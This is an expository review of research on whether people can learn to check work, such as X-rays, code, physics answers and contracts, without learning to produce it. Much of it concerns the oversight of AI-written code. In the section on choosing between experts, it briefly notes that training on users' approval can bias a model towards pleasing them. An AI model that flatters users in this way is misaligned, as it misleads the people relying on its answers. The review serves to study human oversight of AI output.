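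In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023), 20 undergraduates with no medical training completed the same module. They then saw 288 tissue images for half a second each, half of them normal, and were better than chance at telling which were abnormal and at naming the disease category. Beating chance is a low bar, and some of the test images had already appeared in training. The test also came straight after training, so the study doesn't show how long the skill lasts. It does show that a first impression of abnormality doesn't require years of practice.

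In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) compared novices with professionals. About 140 novices, mostly students, judged whether hip X-rays showed a fracture. During training, the program told them only whether they were right and where any fracture was. Before training, their accuracy was 56%, barely better than guessing. After as many as 1,280 images, the average novice was still less accurate than trainee radiologists.

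The best novices did much better. Based on the top five in each group, the researchers estimated that novices like them would match qualified radiologists after about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes of training. They focused on the top five because radiology also selects its trainees on merit. However, only five radiologists took part, and half of the images had fractures. The task also involved a single question, while radiologists at work have to look for anything that might be wrong. The researchers suggest that some of the radiologists' lead over the average novice may come from conceptual training.

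The skill can extend beyond the training examples. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), novices trained to find tumours over four sessions also improved on new X-rays.

These studies suggest that people can learn a narrow kind of expert recognition by judging cases and getting feedback, without a career in the field. They don't show that being able to write code or contracts is irrelevant to checking them. The learners were making simple diagnoses themselves, and none of the studies compared them with people who had spent the same time producing something else.

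Producing work may help people learn to check it, partly because it gives them feedback. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, computer scientist Spinellis (2026) points out that programmers who try to change unfamiliar code without understanding it usually fail, and so learn that they haven't understood it. A reviewer who approves an AI's change after it passes automated tests gets no such feedback. If feedback is what matters, checkers might get it in other ways, such as by reviewing work with known faults.

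### Errors that look right

Most of today's experienced reviewers learned to recognize errors from human mistakes, and the patterns they learned may not fit an AI's mistakes. People make slips, misunderstand the specification or become overconfident, and Spinellis argues that a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can probably catch most of the resulting faults. A language model builds code by repeatedly adding a probable next piece, so Spinellis expects the result to look correct even when it is faulty.

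According to the recognition model, a fault raises doubt only if something violates the reviewer's expectations, and fluent code may violate none of them. Some familiar warning signs may also stop working. Careless names and a muddled layout in a person's program might suggest careless logic, but an AI can write tidy code whether or not the logic is sound. Similarly, a few signs of infection in the neonatal unit are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who had learned only the adult signs would misread them.

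Experts can sometimes spot errors of a kind they haven't seen before. If an AI calls a function that doesn't exist, a programmer who knows the library should notice that the name looks wrong. Klein considers it a mark of expertise to see that a case is abnormal even when it fits no known type. Experts are most likely to miss errors that closely resemble good work.

Spinellis gives an argument but no measurements, and his explanation is incomplete. Companies also train models on whether their code passes tests, which should remove some faults but leave the ones that the tests miss. Because models learn from code that people wrote, they probably also repeat many human bugs that reviewers already know. Researchers could test his explanation directly by giving experienced reviewers programs written by people and by AI, with similar faults and no indication of who wrote them, and comparing the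 reviewers' d′ on each.

If the old patterns don't transfer, reviewers could try to learn new ones the way the novices learned to see fractures. A company could collect its AI's known mistakes, mix them with sound work and tell reviewers the right answer after each item. Chen and colleagues found that repeating images worked about as well as showing new ones, so the collection might not have to be huge. They also found that people trained only on the harder images were less accurate than people trained on a mixture. But the collection could include only mistakes that somebody had already caught.

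## Do judges, referees and editors need to have done the work they judge?

Many professions already pay people to find faults in work they did not produce. Football referees, film critics, book editors, auditors, patent examiners and building inspectors all do it, and people who rate machine translations or AI-written peer reviews have recently joined them. Most of them rely on more than one of the following:

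| What the judge relies on | Who relies on it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Building inspectors, football referees, patent examiners | Faults that no rule mentions |
| Results that anyone can observe | Restaurant critics, product testers | Faults that take years to appear |
| Long exposure to good and bad examples | Book editors, film critics, livestock judges | Faults unlike any in the examples |
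| The producer's explanation | Auditors, patent examiners | Explanations that sound right but aren't |
| Past or present practice | Journal referees, senior programmers, many sports judges | Changes in the work since they last did it |

A building inspector measures the height of a stair against the building code, checks whether a pipe holds pressure, and looks at the wiring before the plasterboard goes up. None of this requires the skill to wire a house. But many inspectors come from the building trades, and a former electrician may notice more.

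Auditors and referees are weaker evidence than they seem that people can check work without the skill to produce it. US rules bar an audit firm from keeping the books of a listed company it audits, but the auditors know how to keep books. Most journal referees write papers themselves. Football referees are a clearer case of checking without that skill, because few top referees played professionally. But they apply the laws of the game and don't judge how well people play.

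### Players and watchers

In sport, researchers can compare people who do something with people who mostly watch it. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed video clips of free shots to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Half the shots went in. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, between 426 and 1,623 milliseconds after the start, and the ball left the player's hand 781 milliseconds in. The viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

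The players were right on 67% of clips, the watchers on 44% and the students on 40%. The reported statistics imply that the players led the watchers by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The players were wrong on only 4% of clips, compared with 17% for the watchers and 10% for the students, who more often said they didn't know. Although the watchers watched basketball for about eight hours a week, they were right only 72% of the time when they gave an answer, compared with 95% for the players.

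The players' advantage came mostly from the early clips, in which they had to read the shooter's body. On the two longest clips, when the ball was close to the basket, almost nobody made a mistake. Being able to play helped people predict the result but wasn't necessary once they could see it.

In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated viewers' brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response in their hand and forearm muscles. Only the players responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots, and only in a hand muscle when the clip ended as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only difference in posture between a miss and a success. This fits the idea that practising a movement makes people more sensitive to errors in it, but the experiment doesn't show whether writing contracts does the same for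 lawyers.

Selection could explain some of the players' lead, since professional teams may recruit people who were already good at reading movement. The watchers were also nine years older on average. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of watchers over students. The observed gap was 3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a student lead of about 13 points to a watcher lead of about 20.

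The watchers included coaches, who were former players and had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. If the coaches had done better than the journalists, that would suggest that past practice has a lasting benefit, but the paper reports the two groups' results together.

Gymnastics judging is closer to checking, because the judge scores a finished performance. In one video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on a balance-beam skill, and those who could perform the skill judged better than those who could not. But when Pizzera, Möller and Plessner had 35 judges rate 21 gymnasts on the vault, in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, they found no difference in accuracy between judges who could perform the skill and those who could not. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate. Those who could do the vault looked in much the same places as the highly licensed judges and paid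 more attention to the gymnasts' feet, but this did not make their scores more accurate.

Even if the 35 judges split evenly, a comparison that small would often miss a difference of less than about one standard deviation. The balance-beam result may not be due to the skill itself, because nobody assigned judges at random to learn it. Judges who can still perform on a beam may have been better gymnasts or had more recent coaching. The evidence suggests that doing a physical skill may help people judge it, but not that judges must be able to do what they score.

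### Learning to judge by talking

Judging a scientific paper depends on following an argument. Sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a field's language and judgements gained by talking with its practitioners rather than by practising. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a community needs people who do the work in order to develop such a language, but that an individual can learn it through conversation alone. They say peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without interactional expertise, and that it helps explain how people can coach a sport they never played.

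Collins, his own best-known test case, spent about a decade among physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. He could not do the calculations or help build the detectors. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes how one of the physicists wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other physicists then read the answers without knowing who wrote them. Seven could not tell which were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

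In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he took a more elaborate test that also measured checking. Several groups answered eight new questions, and several marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The maximum mark was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
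|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |

The marks Collins gave are more relevant here. He put the specialists ten points ahead of the other physicists, and the specialists put the gap at eight. The social scientists who didn't know the field could barely tell the groups apart. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, also marked the answers. One rated the specialists well above everyone else, but the other's marks were close to random. In this small test, long conversation with specialists prepared people to judge better than being able to do the work in a neighbouring field.

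Collins also made a mistake that shows what happens when such a checker's knowledge is out of date. One question asked what noise a detector avoids by being underground. He thought the physicists had it wrong, because he remembered that the main problem was wind changing the density of the air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered much more. So he raised a false alarm by marking down correct answers. He thinks a short conversation would have corrected him.

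Neither test shows that Collins could check all of a physicist's work. The first excluded mathematics, and someone who can't do a calculation can't be expected to find a mistake in one. The questions also gave him specific things to think about, whereas a referee has to work out which part of a paper deserves suspicion. When he later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he got into a heated dispute with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile".

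Collins did better in an argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already nearly quiet enough, and that the full-size detector would gain the rest of its sensitivity from being 100 times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the big machine would. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new sources of noise, though he thought engineers could deal with them. Collins had exposed a real gap in an expert's reasoning, but he was drawing on the objections of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, so he was at least partly confirming a problem that someone else had alleged rather than detecting it himself.

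Some of what Collins learned was about people. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose early claims other physicists had rejected, published a paper linking his old gravitational-wave results to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber no longer had any credibility. An outsider with only the paper to go on would not have known this. Collins found this kind of knowledge the hardest to recover. When physicists detected a promising signal in 2015, he knew, even roughly, only 20 of the 45 people whose emails about it he had saved.

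### Choosing between two experts

Most people who need expert advice can't spend ten years with the experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He traces the question back to Socrates, who asked whether a layman can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can't check the testimony against memory, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

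Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists five sources of evidence that Goldman suggests for judging between experts: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy thinks these are good criteria but doubts that novices can apply them without some of the expertise they lack. He thinks they mainly help people who already trust the right sources to extend that trust to new ones.

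Skill in argument is least useful as a sign of expertise when the expert is a fluent AI. Levy points out that a smooth rebuttal shows familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, and that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. A language model can write a plausible rebuttal for either side in seconds.

Agreement between advisers is useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If one copies the other, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. When two answers from the same model agree, their accuracy is probably somewhere in between, and the user can't easily tell where.

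Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle that agreement which isn't independent adds nothing. The objection has some merit, since a doctor who adopts a colleague's diagnosis has at least decided that the colleague is worth following. But this reason doesn't apply to a second copy of a model, because its agreement with the first involves no such decision.

Ratings by qualified assessors still help. Independent evaluators can test a model much as a medical board examines a doctor. However, a doctor who passes the hard questions can almost certainly answer the easy ones, and this is less safe to assume about AI. Interests also matter, because the company selling a model has a commercial interest in it, and training on users' approval can bias the model towards pleasing them. But knowing this doesn't help a user choose between two answers from the same model, because both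 share the bias.

Of the ways a novice can judge an expert, checking track records works best for AI. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. An AI can also answer thousands of questions with known answers, which would give it a longer record than any human consultant. But a record describes average performance, and a novice with one contract to sign wants to know whether the AI is right about that contract. The record also becomes less informative when the company replaces the model.

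Jurors can ask whether a witness was there, and people checking AI output can also ask a similar question. If an AI cites a court case, a log may show whether it opened the judgment. Checking the log requires no legal training, though the log won't show whether the AI understood the case.

Levy concedes that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch, because the novice can build on what the experts agree on. Two AI drafts of the same analysis could help a checker in a similar way, since the places where they differ show where to look. But if both drafts contain the same error, comparing them won't reveal it.

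### Producers who check themselves

Inspectors, auditors and referees usually see work that its producer has already checked. Suppose builders make 100 faults and fix 80 of them. An inspector who catches half of the remaining 20 misses 10. If the builders stopped checking, the same inspector would miss 50. An inspector's good results may therefore depend heavily on the builders' own checks. AI systems can also check their own work, and coding systems often run tests, but a model that has misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

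A builder who hides a bad joint also risks a lawsuit, and a researcher who invents data risks their career. An inspector or referee can therefore assume that most of the work is an honest attempt, and can question the producer about the rest. An AI has no licence or career to lose, and the person who checks and signs its work often takes on the liability. For example, a lawyer who files an AI's brief has to answer for its citations.

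Finally, human producers make different mistakes. Suppose one electrician in 200 wires houses in a faulty way that an inspector has never learned to recognise. If the electricians do equal amounts of work, the inspector wrongly passes about one house in 200. If a single AI model designs the wiring for every house and makes the same mistake each time, the inspector wrongly passes all of them.

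## Can people learn to read and check work without learning to produce it?

Most inspectors, auditors and journal referees learned to do some of the work before they judged it. The fastest way to train a checker without that experience might be to teach checking directly. Programming teachers have collected much of the evidence on whether this could succeed. Many of their students finish a first course unable to write a program, and the teachers wanted to know whether those students could at least read one.

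### Reading programs and writing them

In 2001, researchers set a programming task for students at several universities, and most didn't come close to finishing it. A popular explanation was that the students couldn't break a problem into smaller parts. Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, tested another explanation, that many students couldn't reliably read code either. They gave multiple-choice questions to 941 students in seven countries, most at or near the end of their first semester of programming. Some questions asked what a short program would produce, so students had to work through it step by step, or "trace" it. Others described what a program should do, showed it with one line missing, and gave four options for that line.

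In one tracing question, the program appears to count the numbers that two lists have in common. The lists are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, which share three numbers. But the program works backwards from the end of each list and stops before the first position, so it never compares the two 1s, and the answer is 2. About 65% of the students got this right. In the second-weakest quarter of the class, about 30% answered 3. They probably recognized what the program seemed meant to do but missed what it did. Reviewers approve plausible but faulty code in the same way.

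A missing-line question was harder. The program had to count "inversions", pairs of numbers in a list where the larger one comes first. Only 51% chose the right line, and the most popular wrong choices made the program stop one place too early. On the list 4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 3, such a program never reaches the 3, so it can miss three of the ten inversions. These students had a clear specification and only four lines to compare, which is much more help than a reviewer usually gets.

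Of the 556 students who answered all twelve questions, 23% scored four or less, where guessing would give an average of three. One institution supplied more than half of these students, and without it the share was 29%. Lister and colleagues concluded that many students lack reading skills that they need before they can write programs to solve problems. If reading does come before writing, some people should be able to learn to read programs without learning to write them, which would help anyone who wants to train checkers.

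In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) looked for an order among these skills in the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first semester of Java.

| What the students had to do | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Trace simple code without loops | 77% |
| Find breaches of the language's grammar in a page of code | 66% |
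| Trace loops | 48% |
| Explain in plain English what some code does | 40% |
| Write code | 37% |
| Say why faulty code sometimes stops with a particular error | 25% |

Asking students to explain a program in plain English tests a skill that reviewers need. Lopez and colleagues describe earlier research in which some students correctly explained a program line by line, while others summarized what the whole program did. Academics who answered the same question almost always summarized it. A reviewer has to compare a program with its specification, which is hard to do from a list of what each line does. Students who traced less than half of the code correctly could rarely give a summary, so students seem to learn tracing first.

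*A closer look at tracing, explaining and code writing skills* (2009), a follow-up study, found that students' marks for tracing loops accounted for 15% of the variation in their marks for writing code, and their marks for explaining code accounted for 7%. Together, the two accounted for 46%. That is a substantial link, but 38 students are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The link also doesn't show that people need to be able to write code in order to read it. Students who worked harder, or had programmed before, would probably do better at both. The hierarchy the researchers proposed has the opposite order, with reading as a step towards writing. All 38 students had spent the semester learning to write code, so their marks can't show how well someone would read code after a semester of learning only to read it.

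At least a quarter of the class did well on the simplest tracing questions but badly on writing, which should not happen if reading code requires the ability to write it. About three-quarters scored at least 6 out of 10 on those tracing questions, and about half scored no more than 3.5 out of 12 on writing, so the two groups must overlap. But one of the tracing questions asked only for the values of three variables after a few lines of arithmetic, which is much easier than writing a loop. A fair comparison would need reading and writing tasks of equal difficulty. The students also did worse on the crash question, which required them to diagnose a fault, than on writing code. This suggests that reading could sometimes be harder than writing, though the students may simply not have learned much about that type of error.

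### Learning from wrong answers

Experiments, unlike exams, can separate the effects of practising one skill from those of practising the other. Mathematics teachers often use worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution. In an erroneous worked example, the solution contains a mistake that the student has to find or explain.

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) gave university students worked solutions to probability problems, either all correct or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. They reported that students who already knew the basics did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture. Students who knew little learned more from correct solutions alone, and when incorrect solutions were included, it helped them to have the errors marked. Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson (2012) worked with younger students who were learning about decimals. Those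 who compared correct solutions with incorrect ones learned more than those who compared pairs of correct solutions.

Unlike those two experiments, a 2014 study by Deanne Adams, Bruce McLaren and colleagues compared checking with producing. Its 208 middle-school students were also learning decimals. One group found, explained and corrected a fictional student's mistakes, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the students who had corrected mistakes scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher and were better at judging whether their own answers were right, though they had enjoyed the lessons less.

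The decimal study is good evidence that practice at checking can teach people to produce. It is weaker evidence for training people who only check, because the students both found and corrected the mistakes, and correcting them is a small amount of production. They also knew that every example contained a mistake. The test measured how well they solved decimal problems, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have found in a mix of right and wrong answers.

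The generation effect seems to support the opposite conclusion. People remember material better if they have produced it than if they have only read it. In experiments from 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed some people both words of pairs such as "rapid" and "fast", and gave others only the first word and the initial letter of the second. Those who had to come up with "fast" themselves remembered it better.

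These findings are compatible, because a student who explains a mistake generates the explanation. Both suggest that checkers learn from the parts of the job that require them to come up with their own answer. Reading and approving a sound contract requires very little of this. The effect also concerns memory, and someone who drafted a contract might remember it almost word for word and still not notice the loophole in it.

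Some theories of learning give production a larger role. Osano cites a tradition in which people form mathematical concepts by carrying out procedures, so that a student builds the idea of a function by working with functions. On this view, a learner who skips the procedures lacks the concepts needed to check work. The calculator is the obvious counterexample, since students stopped doing much of their arithmetic by hand, teachers put more weight on number sense, and the feared collapse in competence didn't happen. Osano replies that those students had usually learned the basics before they got the calculator, and that they still had to learn to set up models and write proofs because a calculator can't. AI can attempt all of these tasks, so on this argument the calculator is weak evidence that people can learn to check work without learning to produce it.

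### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request, and half worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It focused on finding and diagnosing errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, because the researchers considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code.

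The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance. Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, suggests that the programmers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Writing code without AI therefore gave them practice at both checking and producing, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

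The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
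| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The five people in the top two rows are the most relevant to someone who hopes to learn by reading. They let the AI write the code and studied what it wrote, and they averaged about 75%, slightly above the programmers who worked without AI. The people who had the AI do the checking got the lowest scores and took the longest.

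Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and they chose their own way of working. Someone who stops to ask why the code works may be more curious, or better at Python, than someone who doesn't. All 52 participants could also already write Python, so none of them was learning to read code without any ability to write it. They took the quiz immediately after the task and weren't tested again weeks later.

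Other trials also find that results depend on how people use AI, but most of them test production. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades without that loss. By contrast, in a proctored trial with 211 participants that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews, people with ordinary access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. As in the Trio trial, participants chose how to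 use the assistant.

### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

Reading may teach less when people have no particular reason to read carefully. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. They randomly assigned some students a coding agent that edited the program directly, and the students then accepted or rejected its changes. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their program and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

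The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts of it.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
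| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. This looks like the generation effect, and it matters less for checking than it seems to, because a reviewer normally has the code on the screen. The results on the third question are more worrying, because students could see the code and still often failed to say what it was for.

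The last question comes closest to checking. One version asked what would happen if a loop left out the last row of the board, a fault a reviewer might have to catch. The two groups did equally well on this question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how a program behaves, even if they don't learn what is in it. If the second explanation is right, working with agents would harm checking less than the overall scores imply.

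Afterwards, every student had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users started from better code, and the researchers estimate that this helped them about as much as their weaker understanding held them back. That estimate is less certain than the other results, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well students understood their programs.

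The seven agent users who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let changes through by typing the next prompt. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, but they still scored below the chatbot users, whose average works out at about 84%. Among both agent and chatbot users, students who had known more at the start understood their programs better.

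Asking for explanations didn't obviously help either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, about the same as those who pasted in the task requirements. This seems at odds with the Trio trial, but six students are too few to be conclusive.

This experiment doesn't test what checking practice can teach, because nobody had told the students that questions would follow, and only 16% expected to have to extend their programs. Some said they saw no need to review the code because they could look at the working game, which was a reasonable check for tic-tac-toe. The experiment shows that people who can see a good result often don't read the work behind it, and that the reading most of them did taught them less than writing would have.

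### Planting bugs on purpose

A teacher can give students a reason to read code by making sure it is wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, did this in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described what a program should do, and an AI model wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the system had the model add a small fault before the student saw it. For example, a program that counted negative numbers might count each of them twice. The system checked that the faulty version still ran and failed the tests. Prompting the AI again produced another faulty version, so students usually had to repair the code themselves.

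The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students. Some faults were planted, and others arose naturally when the AI's own code failed the tests, often because the prompt had been unclear. When the first code they received had a planted fault, 68% began by editing it, compared with 45% for natural faults. Of those who edited, 92% repaired a planted fault before prompting again, and 63% repaired a natural one. The typical repair of a planted fault changed only four characters. The researchers point out that planted faults were easier partly by design, because the rest of the program was already right.

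Many students thought the exercise was useful. One compared it to chess puzzles, which train a player to spot tactics in real games. Another valued the chance to fix errors they would "maybe not encounter coding by myself". This is an advantage of practicing checking over practicing production, because people who debug only their own code see only the mistakes they tend to make. About 64% of students said they understood their own code better than code from an AI. Pădurean and colleagues review earlier research which found that people who can write code can't necessarily debug it, so there is a case for teaching debugging separately, even to people who write code every day.

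But the exercise left out the hardest part of checking, which is detecting an error in work that might be sound. The system ran the tests and showed students which ones had failed, so they already knew that the code was faulty. They still had to locate and repair the fault, which is harder than confirming an error that somebody has pointed out. Only about 7% of the AI's replies contained correct code, so a student who assumed that everything was wrong would nearly always have been right. The exercise therefore offered almost no practice at recognising sound work and no way to measure false alarms.

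The study also had no comparison group and no test before or after. The high repair rates show that beginners could do the exercise, but not that they learned from it. The students were also learning to write C in an ordinary programming course during the same weeks.

### Who might learn this way

The clearest successes involve narrow tasks with a definite right answer, such as the decimal problems and the hip X-rays that novices learned to check for fractures. Learners find out within seconds whether they were right, and a teacher can produce hundreds of examples. Someone whose job is to catch one familiar type of fault could plausibly train entirely on examples of it.

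For broader work, the people most able to learn checking without production may be those who already know something similar. The students who gained from unmarked errors in Große and Renkl's work were the stronger ones, and the Trio users who learned by reading could already program in Python. An experienced Python programmer who has never used Trio might therefore learn to review Trio code mostly by reviewing it. That is very different from teaching code review to someone who has never written a program, even though neither can write Trio code yet.

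Professionals may also need their own base of skill. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts while they had AI. On a later task without it, only the senior lawyers in the AI group did better than colleagues who had never had it. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either poorly or well, which the researchers took to mean that AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. The experiment tested drafting, so it doesn't show whether the juniors who fell behind had also become worse at spotting a bad draft.

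A direct test would randomly assign some learners to produce work and others to check it. Python programmers new to Trio would be good subjects. The learners assigned to checking would see a mix of sound and faulty programs, without test results, and both groups would check new programs immediately after training and again some weeks later. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the study would need about 100 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the Trio trial.

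None of the experiments here tested this with experienced professionals, or with contracts, audits or medical reports. No quick test shows that a contract is faulty, so a course that taught only checking would need someone who understands contracts to write faulty examples and explain what is wrong with each. The course would therefore still depend on people who had learned the work in some other way.

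## Do experienced programmers and radiologists catch more of an AI's mistakes?

Employers rely on experienced people to check what an AI produces. A company that asks a senior programmer to approve AI-written code assumes that years in the job make someone better at finding faults. A programmer with twenty years' experience has probably reviewed more code than a junior colleague, seen more kinds of fault and got to know the company's systems better, but may write less code now. Researchers have measured some of these differences separately, and not all of them help people find faults.

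### Finding security flaws in people's code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have had a lower threshold for flagging code rather than a better ability to tell real flaws from sound code (a higher d′). However, 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

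Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java from a program for managing employees' vacations. The version given to 80 reviewers allowed SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. The version given to the other 66 let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive, so anyone who "bought" minus ten days would receive money. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't validate what users enter.

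At first the reviewers didn't know that the experiment was about security. Of those given the code with the SQL injection, 65% found it, but only 21% of the other group noticed the missing check. Braz and colleagues then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did.

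SQL injection is a well-known vulnerability, and people who found it straight away often said they knew about it or had dealt with it before. Those who found it on the second look mostly said they had needed a reminder to think about security, which a checklist might also provide. A reminder helped much less when the flaw was less well known.

Neither years as a professional developer nor years of using Java clearly predicted who found the flaw on the first review. Reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did predict it. How often people wrote code made no clear difference, but most of them wrote code every day, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who have stopped coding. The analysis also considered about two dozen characteristics at once, so it could have missed a modest effect of years of experience. People described their habits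 after the review, when they knew the study was about security, and those who had spotted the flaw may have been more likely to call themselves security-minded.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through. All came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. Reviewers who had done more reviews for the project were more likely to miss the flaw. But reviewers who had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of that file, or who had often reviewed code with the same author, were more likely to catch it.

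Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may get tired or hurry, or that finding security flaws takes a special skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. The hardest changes may also go to the most experienced reviewers, which would make experience look harmful even if it helped. Nor can the comparison separate experience in reviewing code from experience in writing it, because the people who had reviewed the most code had usually also written the most. The two counts were so closely linked that the researchers kept only the count of reviews.

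The reviewers' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of the 75 failures to release memory or another resource after use. They caught only 9 of the 81 failures to check input, and 3 of the 65 cases in which a program kept using a resource after releasing it. A reviewer can often recognise a dangerous function from a single line, but may have to follow a resource through several files to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

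These proportions depend partly on how well two searches worked, so they aren't hit rates. Paul and colleagues found the caught flaws by searching review comments for words such as "overflow", and the missed ones by searching the project's bug records. Every change they studied contained a flaw, so the comparison can't show how often the reviewers raised false alarms.

### Reviewing what an AI wrote

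The best-known early experiment on security and AI assistants tested people writing code, not reviewing it. Neil Perry and colleagues (2022) asked programmers to complete security-related tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 and some without. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. *scicode-lint* (2026) notes that those with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The model is long out of date, so we can learn little about current assistants from these rates, but the experiment showed that people can accept a well-known kind of flaw while feeling more confident about their work.

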